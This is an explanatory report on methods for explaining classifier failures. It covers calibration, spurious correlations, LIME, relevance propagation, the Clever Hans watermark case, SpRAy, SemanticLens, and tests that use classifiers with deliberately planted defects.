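# Methods for explaining when and why deep learning classifiers fail

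## What a classifier failure is and what explains one

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an X-ray or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. A deep learning classifier does this with a neural network, which is made of layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numerical weights in these layers to fit labelled examples. Such networks help to read medical scans, detect pedestrians and filter abusive comments. Many of their mistakes are failure modes, which are errors that recur under a common condition, such as an unusual camera position or a particular word in the text.

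A neural network learns its rules during training, so an engineer cannot find a failure mode by reading the code. Some methods search for the inputs a classifier gets wrong, and others trace the errors to an association it learned, a fault in the data or a part of the network. This work belongs to a wider field called explainable AI or interpretability. Most of it produces post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's behaviour produced by a separate method.

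### From an input to a class and a confidence

An image enters the network as an array of pixel values. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer gives one score, the logit, for each class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the usual final step, the softmax function, which turns the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

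$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest p, and that p is the confidence. If the logits for car, truck and bus are 3, 1 and 0, the values of p are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the output is "car" with confidence 0.84. The values add up to one for any input, so the classifier would also label a photograph of a giraffe as a car, a truck or a bus, with a confidence of at least one third.

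A classifier's confidence would be useful for detecting failures if it were reliable. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident. The average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while the two were nearly equal for a five-layer network of a 1998 design.

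Newer image models tend to be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested ConvNeXt, which classified 86.2% of the images in the standard ImageNet benchmark correctly. Its confidence was too low, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Rescaling the logits by a single constant, fitted on held-out data, cut the gap to 1.6 points. This correction works on data similar to the data used to fit it. On heavily corrupted images, the same kind of rescaling widened the gap by 3.4 points for EVA, another recent model. A confidence cut-off tuned on familiar images may therefore let errors through on unfamiliar ones.

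### What test accuracy hides

The usual measure of a classifier is its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled examples held back from training. A classifier with 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images makes 500 errors, and 200 of those errors could fall among 400 images that share some property.

| | Images | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the property | 400 | 200 | 50% |
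| All other images | 9,600 | 300 | about 97% |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

A slice is a subset whose members share a describable property. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives photographs of vintage cars as an example, and counts a model as underperforming on a slice when its results there are significantly worse than overall. The slice in the table makes up 4% of the images and 40% of the errors. Because the slice is so small, the classifier's performance on it has little effect on overall accuracy, which would have been 93% if the classifier had got all 400 images wrong and 97% if it had got them all right.

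Calibration does not reveal the failure on the slice either. If the network gave all 10,000 images a confidence of 0.95, it would be perfectly calibrated by the definition above and still be wrong on half the slice.

The same thing happens with real classifiers. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays and had a radiologist sort the 643 fractures in the test data by type. The network detected 98.1% of all the fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed roughly 12 fractures, about four of them subtle, so 6% of the cases accounted for about a third of the misses. The difference was statistically significant, though four misses is a small number to draw conclusions from. The study was motivated by the concern that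 serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, which puts the dangerous cases in the small subgroups.

Text classifiers can show much larger gaps. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, a widely used language model, to flag toxic comments. Its accuracy was 92.6% on average but 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups, formed by pairing each label (toxic or not) with each of eight identities mentioned in the comments.

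An evaluator can compute such figures only for groups marked in the data. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically important failures in medical imaging do not always correspond to the metadata available to developers.

### When it fails, and why

For the 200 errors in the table, we can ask which inputs the classifier fails on and why it fails on them. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) drew a similar distinction in *Towards Accountable AI* for systems built from several models. They used the content of a system's inputs to explain when it fails, and the state of its components to explain how it fails. For a single classifier, the cause can be a learned association, a defect in the data or a part of the network.

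A search can find inputs that a classifier gets wrong without showing why. One search found that an image classifier had trouble with cars seen from inside. The training set may have held few such photographs, labellers may have filed them under "seat", or the network may have learned to associate the class "car" with wheels and roads. Each of these causes would need a different fix. For some decisions, though, the cause hardly matters. If a diagnostic model does worse on younger patients, a children's hospital has reason enough not to use it.

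An engineer can also know the cause of a classifier's failures without having a list of them. Suppose the engineer establishes that a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds uses the background of the picture. This usually gives the right answer, because most photographs of waterbirds show water. Whether the classifier mislabels a duck on a lawn depends on how much weight it gives the grass relative to the bill and feet, and the engineer will have to run it on such pictures to find out.

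### Where defects come from

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), sorted defects by the point at which they enter, as groundwork for an experiment on deliberately broken classifiers. Their scheme follows the two steps of supervised learning:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta), \qquad y_{\text{test}} = f_{\hat\theta}(x_{\text{test}})$$

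Training picks the weights θ that minimize the loss L, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Prediction then applies the network f with those weights to a new input. A failure can come from the training data, as when every bird in it appears against a blue sky; from the model, as when a bug resets some of the weights after training; or from the test input, as when the software in use prepares images differently from the software used in training.

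Adebayo and colleagues concede that the scheme may not neatly capture failures with several causes. The blue-sky failure is arguably one of these, since the defect lies in the training data but no error appears until someone submits an image of a bird in a forest.

The blue sky is an example of a spurious correlation, a link between an input property and the label that holds in the training data but has no bearing on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines the term formally. People first decide which input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and any correlation between the target and another feature is spurious. A model that bases its decisions on such a correlation has learned a shortcut.

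Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, are on water more often than landbirds are. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures in a collection carry a photographer's signature. More careful collection would remove the second kind of correlation but not the first, which would appear even in a perfectly representative sample.

Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on the classifier's purpose. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. Statisticians normally use a stricter criterion and call a correlation spurious when changing one variable would not change the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon explains their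 correlation, so altering the tide would not brighten the sky, but the correlation is stable and could still be useful for prediction. Showing that a classifier uses a non-causal cue therefore does not by itself show a defect. It also matters whether the cue will stay predictive where people intend to use the classifier, and whether they would accept a decision based on it.

Training does little to steer a network away from shortcuts, because the loss depends only on the predictions and the labels. A prediction based on the water has the same loss as the same prediction based on the bird. When the cue is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended feature, training tends to favour the cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.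 A test set from the same source as the training set usually contains the same cue, in which case a shortcut raises the test score.

### Kinds of explanation

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups explanations by whether they attribute an output to parts of the input, training examples or components of the network. This report adds concepts and slices to those three categories.

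- A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. One simple method covers a patch of the image with a grey square and measures how far the prediction moves; drawn over the image, the scores form a saliency map.
- A concept-based explanation uses properties that people have names for. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures of striped things, find the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from random pictures, and compute for what share of zebra images a small step in that direction would raise the "zebra" score. The result covers a whole class, whereas a saliency map covers a single picture.
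- Influential training examples are those whose absence would most change a given prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate that change with a formula, because retraining the network once for every example would take far too long.
- A slice with a high error rate describes where the errors are. Slice discovery is the automatic search for such slices when nobody has labelled the property that their members share.
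- Internal features are patterns of activity in neurons, layers or larger circuits of the network. Researchers often study them by ablation, which means switching a part off and observing whether the behaviour changes.

A slice describes when a classifier fails, while the other kinds of explanation mainly address why. Despite their different names, the techniques overlap. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods for inputs, training data and components all use the same few operations, the simplest of which is to remove something and measure the difference.

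### Four tests of an explanation

An explanation can look convincing and be wrong, so it needs a test that does not depend on how it looks. The most direct one is whether it predicts errors on new data. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, applied this to failure hypotheses, statements in words of where a model does worse. For a model f, a class of images D and the group Φ within it that fits the description, they define

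$$\text{Gap}(f, \Phi) = \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } D - \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } \Phi$$

and count the hypothesis as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold, which they set at 20 percentage points. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of images rich in errors and wrote 180 hypotheses. For 136 of these the researchers found enough matching images to check, and 70 of the 136, or 51%, were correct. How well a description fitted the images on display had no significant association with whether it was right. Even when it fitted at least 15 of the 20 images from a slice discovery method, only 60% of the hypotheses held up. A group assembled from errors can share an obvious property although the model handles most images with that property perfectly well.

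Researchers can test claims about what causes a failure by planting a defect in a classifier and checking whether the explanation method identifies it. Because they planted the defect, they know the right answer, which they almost never do with a classifier from ordinary use. However, a method that identifies planted defects may still miss defects that nobody anticipated.

A third test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but a network trained on that data may or may not use the word. The researchers had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspected cue while keeping the relation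 between the sentences, and measured how far the classifier's output moved. Of ten cues that correlated with a label, BERT used nine and a related model, RoBERTa, used six. Neither model used the cue of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10. Even a strong correlation in the data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses the cue. The edits are imperfect evidence too, because removing one cue can change other things about the sentence.

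Finally, an explanation should help people make better decisions, such as whether to release a model or overrule a prediction. Researchers seldom check whether it does. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could identify 128 (0.7%) that tested their explanations on people. The search matched words in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed human studies mentioned only in the body of a paper, but even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Many of the 128 asked participants whether an explanation seemed explainable, or which of two they preferred. These answers measure approval, and people can approve of an explanation that leads them to the wrong decision.

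## Snow behind wolves, a watermark on horses, and the explanation of single predictions

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier. LIME runs the classifier many times and needs no access to its internals. Unlike most of their successors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested their method on people.

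### Fitting a simple model around one image

LIME divides an image into patches of adjacent, similar-looking pixels. It makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the classifier's output for every copy. Then it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible. A patch's weight in this model is its attribution.

A linear model cannot imitate a neural network on all images, but it may do so for small changes to one image. Copies with few hidden patches therefore count for more in the fit. Let f be the classifier's probability for the class in question, x the image, z an altered copy, z′ the list of ones and zeros that records which patches of z are visible, and g the linear model. LIME picks the g that solves

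$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum measures how badly g imitates f, with each copy weighted by its proximity π to the original. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. The term Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g uses at most K patches and to infinity if it uses more.

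Suppose an image has only two patches, the snow and the animal, and each hidden patch halves the weight of a copy.

| Snow | Animal | Classifier's "wolf" probability | Weight | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.90 | 1 | 0.89 |
| visible | hidden | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| hidden | visible | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The best fit is g = 0.11 + 0.68 × snow + 0.10 × animal. The coefficient for snow is nearly seven times the one for the animal, and with K = 1 the explanation would include only the snow.

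This procedure cannot explain some behaviour. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible, because the tint is everywhere. A linear model also misrepresents a classifier that responds to two patches only in combination. The size of the linear model's remaining error gives some warning of this, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing it to the user. They tested LIME's faithfulness on simple text classifiers that used at most ten words per prediction, and it recovered over 90% of those words. The same test cannot be run on a deep network, because there is no known list of the features it used.

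### The husky in the snow

For their best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately built a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then fitted a logistic regression to features of these photographs from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. The shortcut was therefore in a small linear classifier that used a deep network's features. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

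The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were on images of a wolf without snow in the background and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the algorithm in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered again.

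| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but most of the students distrusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and 12 had thought of snow, among other guesses, from the pictures alone. No control group answered twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from a second look at the same ten pictures. The experiment also did not include a sound classifier, so it does not show whether the explanations would have made students distrust a good model too.

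A less famous experiment in the same paper is arguably better evidence, because nobody had planted the defect. A text classifier sorted messages from internet newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94.0% test accuracy. LIME showed that it used words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a separately collected set of religious and atheist websites. After the researchers removed many such words and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the websites.

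The researchers then recruited people without machine learning expertise through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them explanations of both versions' predictions. The participants were good at picking the version that did better on the websites, even though it had the lower test score. They also did well with explanations from a cruder method, which deletes words one at a time until the prediction changes, but they did better with LIME's.

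### Passing the score back through the layers

In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction. The method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) needs only one pass back through the network, but it must have access to the weights. It starts from the score of the predicted class and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and repeats this until every pixel has a share, called its relevance.

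The division follows the contributions that the neurons made when the network computed its prediction. If neuron i has activation a and its connection to neuron k has weight w, it contributed the product of the two. It therefore receives that fraction of k's relevance R:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k, \qquad R_i = \sum_k R_{i \leftarrow k}$$

Suppose a network has two input pixels, two hidden neurons A and B, and an output of 5. A contributed 4 to the output and B contributed 1, and these contributions are their relevances. If the first pixel supplied three quarters of A's input and half of B's, its relevance is ¾ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 3.5. The second pixel gets the remaining 1.5, so the relevances of the pixels also add up to the output.

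When positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the relevances become very large. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator or handle positive and negative contributions separately. The choice of rule can change the map, because Bach and colleagues define the method by its constraints, chiefly that relevance must add up to the same total in every layer, and several rules can satisfy them. A map that preserves this total may still be a poor explanation. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that does so but assigns every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against that prediction.

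### The tag on the horse photographs

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, December 2015) used relevance maps to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that describes small regions of the image by a fixed formula, summarises the descriptions as a long list of statistics, and applies a linear classifier to the list.

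The deep network had a much higher mean average precision overall, 72.1% against 60.0%, but on horses the two were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%. Average precision measures ranking. For horses, it is 100% when every photograph with a horse scores above every photograph without one.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined the same two classifiers, the deep network and the Fisher-vector model. The deep network's maps placed the relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector maps placed much of it on a line of copyright text in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this source tag, and many researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing it. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

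The researchers checked the maps by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer labelled it a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show that the tag changes the classifier's output.

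The classifier that relied on the watermark was therefore not a deep one, which retellings can omit. *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a retrospective from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where several of the authors worked, mentions only an image classification model. Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. The Fisher-vector method computes separate statistics for different areas of the picture, so it easily picks up a cue in a fixed corner. The deep network had also been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel", before it was trained on PASCAL VOC. They did not test either reason separately.

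The two classifiers differed in a similar way on boats. The Fisher-vector classifier recognised boats by the water in the lower half of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. The deep network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence of a boat.

### Sorting hundreds of maps

Someone had to read all these maps by eye. A reader may look at 50 horse maps without seeing the one in which the relevance is in an odd place, or may see it and take it for noise. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the maps of a whole class by similarity:

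1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, here 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, which gives a network of links.
4. Work out from the links how many separate groups there are, and show the groups to a person.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W, where W records the links and D the number of links each map has. L has one zero eigenvalue for each group of maps that has no links to the others. For four maps linked in two pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The second is no longer zero, but the jump after it still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for such a jump because groups of real maps are seldom completely separate.

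For the Fisher-vector classifier and the class "horse", SpRAy found four groups of relevance maps. In one group the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on the wooden hurdles of a riding competition. In the other two it was on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. This split suggests a limitation of SpRAy, which treats maps as similar when their relevance falls in the same place and would probably have more trouble with a cue that moves around the picture.

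Clustering the photographs themselves did not isolate the tag, because it covers few pixels and the photographs fell into groups by scene and colour. Those pixels stand out in the relevance maps because the classifier gives them so much weight.

SpRAy also found a defect in the deep network, which had looked sound on horses and boats. The researchers had missed it when they read the relevance maps for all 20 classes. In a small group of aeroplane pictures, the relevance was on the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded wide photographs by repeating the border pixels. When the aeroplane is in flight, this padding makes smooth blue bands above and below it, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane.

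They tested this by changing the filling. Replacing the repeated pixels with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other change. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain sky-blue bands raised the score, and raised it more in wide pictures, which have the bands at the top and bottom, than in upright ones. The network did not depend mainly on the bands, and the researchers did not count how many mistakes the bands caused. They warned that a camera pointed at the sky might produce many false alarms, but did not test this.

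*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) later changed how people read the output by plotting the maps in two dimensions, so that an analyst can inspect the groups directly. The plot uses coordinates that the clustering already computes. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) ran SpRAy on handwritten digits after colouring half of the zeros red, and obtained two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. It also notes that the original paper gives no explicit reason for preferring spectral clustering to other kinds.

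In all of these cases, a person had to recognise the problem from a map or a group of maps. Snow and copyright text are easy to recognise once a map highlights them, and the people who planted the snow and the red zeros knew what to expect. A blurred background would be harder to spot. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports controlled tests in which none of the methods tried helped people who had not been told what to look for.

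### From places in the image to neurons with names

A relevance map shows which part of an image mattered to a prediction, but not which property of that part. Relevance on a patch of skin, for instance, could be due to its colour, its texture or a hair lying across it. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) instead give each neuron a searchable description. Their co-authors Lapuschkin and Samek had worked on SpRAy. Fraunhofer HHI (2025) compares the aim to that of aircraft engineers, who must know and document what each of the more than four million parts in an Airbus A340-600 does.

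SemanticLens uses a second network, CLIP, which represents pictures and texts as embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when a text fits a picture. For each neuron of the classifier under study, it collects the images that activate the neuron most, crops them to the part that matters, and averages their embeddings. About 30 images are enough for a stable average, which serves as the neuron's description, ϑ. To search for "watermark", a user embeds the word and looks for the neuron k with the highest value of

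$$s(\vartheta_{\text{watermark}}, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\text{empty}}, \vartheta_k)$$

where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and "empty" is a text prompt with no concept filled in. An analyst who suspected a copyright tag could thus search for it directly, where the earlier researchers had to come across it in the maps.

A SemanticLens audit starts from two lists, one of properties the classifier should use and one of properties it should not. SemanticLens compares every neuron with both lists and uses an extension of relevance propagation to compute how much each neuron contributes to the class. A neuron that contributes a lot and matches the second list is suspect. A person inspects neurons that match neither list, which gives the audit some chance of finding a cue that nobody listed.

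For the ImageNet class "ox", this inspection revealed neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear with oxen in the training photographs. Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures of palm trees, carts and Indian people without any ox. One such cue alone seldom misled the network, but with all three together, "ox" was among its top five answers for more than half of the pictures. They audited 26 further classes and found that the network used some spurious or background property in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". That count depends on which properties they chose to list as valid, and it does not measure how many errors the spurious or background properties cause.

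The medical case was a network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions in magnified photographs. Some of its neurons matched signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others responded to reddened skin, blue plasters and ruler scale bars. Redness and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while the scale bar counted slightly more towards melanoma than against it. Earlier studies had reported all three as misleading cues in such images, so the auditors knew what to search for.

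Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. They switched off the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the layer before the output, that they had labelled as responding to such cues. Separately, they removed the affected images from the training data, pasted artificial plasters and rulers onto the rest at random so that these were no longer associated with either diagnosis, and retrained the network. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

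Removing neurons and retraining gave different results when the researchers added the misleading cues to clean test images. With the 40 neurons removed, a red tint still cut accuracy on the non-melanoma images by over 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the cues. The search had found neurons that respond to redness, but the network evidently had other ways to use it. An auditor who checked only the score on clean images, which had improved, would have missed this.

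In the same study, more than 200 people recruited online judged how clear or similar the neurons' example images were, and their judgements agreed well with the computed measures. The study did not test whether an audit helps a doctor or an engineer decide if a classifier is fit for use.

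## Classifiers with planted defects as a test of explanations

The people who found the watermark on the horse photographs could not know how many other cues they had missed. Planting the defect avoids this problem. Researchers alter the training data or the weights, confirm that the classifier now has the intended fault, and test whether an explanation method reveals it. They also need a classifier without the fault for comparison, because a method that indicates a fault in every classifier is useless.

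The wolf classifier was an early example of such a test, but it used only one defect and one explanation method, with no sound classifier for comparison. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on four defects, which were in the training data, the model or the test input.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Most of the tests used a small network that tells birds from dogs with 94% accuracy. The researchers planted a spurious correlation by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds.

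An ideal map of this network would put all the relevance on the background. The researchers compared the real maps with this ideal using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while random noise scores almost zero. A more lenient comparison weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, so it partly compares the method with itself. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on this comparison. VarGrad, which records how much a map varies when noise is added to the image, got the highest score on the lenient comparison (0.98) and nearly the lowest on the first (0.075).

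Wrong labels were harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared the map for each mislabelled image with the map for the same image from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so the maps offer little help in finding labelling errors. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, looked more promising in a first trial. When the researchers ranked the training images by influence on their own loss, they had to check 11% of the training set on average to reach a given mislabelled image, compared with about half in random order.

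For the test-input defect, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. The simplest attribution method is the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps from the digit network and from a network trained on clothing had a similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.001. Both maps showed the garment's outline, so someone judging by eye could easily take the digit network's map for a reasonable one.

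### Maps that ignore the upper layers

The remaining defect was a set of accidentally reset weights. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a large ImageNet classifier with random ones, one layer at a time from the top down. Resetting the top layer ruins the predictions, so a faithful map should change. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet and several related methods, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, hardly changed.

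These methods pass scores back through the network and add up positive contributions on the way. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that the result converges to a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of one another. The small network used earlier to illustrate relevance propagation shows the effect. Neuron A passed three quarters of its relevance to the first pixel and one quarter to the second, while B split its relevance equally. Stacking three such layers gives

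$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.50 \\ 0.25 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^3 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.67 & 0.66 \\ 0.33 & 0.34 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column shows where the relevance ends up if it all starts at A, and the second if it all starts at B. After one layer the columns differ a lot, but after three they are almost the same. In a network with a dozen or more layers, the map would hardly depend on what happened in the top layers, where the network determines the class.

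A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, a newer method of explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, and people may be able to name those features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained models. A good score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

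### What the testers went by

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Over 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated whether the classifier was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from the gradient; from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; or from Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.

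The defective classifiers had a reset top layer, entirely random training labels, or training images with a different background planted for each breed. In another condition, the testers saw a sound classifier applied to breeds it had not been trained on. They rejected the reset-layer classifier, the random-label classifier, and the one applied to unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they seldom gave the maps as a reason.

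When the defect was a planted background, the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the predictions were presumably mostly right and the testers had to rely on the maps.

| Average rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Classifier that relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With the first two methods, ratings fell by more than a point and a half, although some testers still recommended the defective classifier. With Integrated Gradients, the defective classifier was rated slightly higher than the sound one. Most testers noticed that the defective classifier's maps highlighted something unexpected, but this did not lead them to firmly reject it.

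No group saw the predictions without maps, so the study could not measure how much the maps helped. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may have relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like. A tester who could not tell whether the predictions were right might pay more attention to the maps.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues was closer to the situation of an engineer who receives a finished medical classifier. Its classifiers estimated the age category of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or recognised dog breeds. In each task, the researchers linked one class to a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of the pre-puberty class.

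To check that a classifier f relied on a signal c, they computed its spurious score for the class j that went with the signal:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c \text{ added}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a classifier assigns 200 untagged X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag switches 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a classifier spurious if its score for a signal was above 0.85, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

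They then defined three measures, each of which compares two explanations. For saliency maps, the comparison again used SSIM.

| Measure | First map | Second map | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious classifier, image with the signal | Ideal map with relevance only on the signal | The map shows the signal |
| Cause for concern | Spurious classifier, image without the signal | Normal classifier, image without the signal | The map gives no warning |
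| False alarm | Normal classifier, image with the signal | Spurious classifier, image with the signal | A sound classifier looks defective |

The results for hand X-rays were as follows. "Gradient methods" are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

| Measure | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
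| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

All four methods showed the tag, but none showed the blur. Guided Backpropagation was best at showing the tag, but it also had the highest false alarm score. This fits the fact that its maps depend little on the upper layers. Maps that are largely independent of the classifier's output will highlight a crisp tag whether or not the classifier relies on it. The other methods had false alarms too. On dog photographs with a tag, the gradient maps of normal classifiers were closer to the ideal "tag only" map (0.76) than those of spurious classifiers (0.71).

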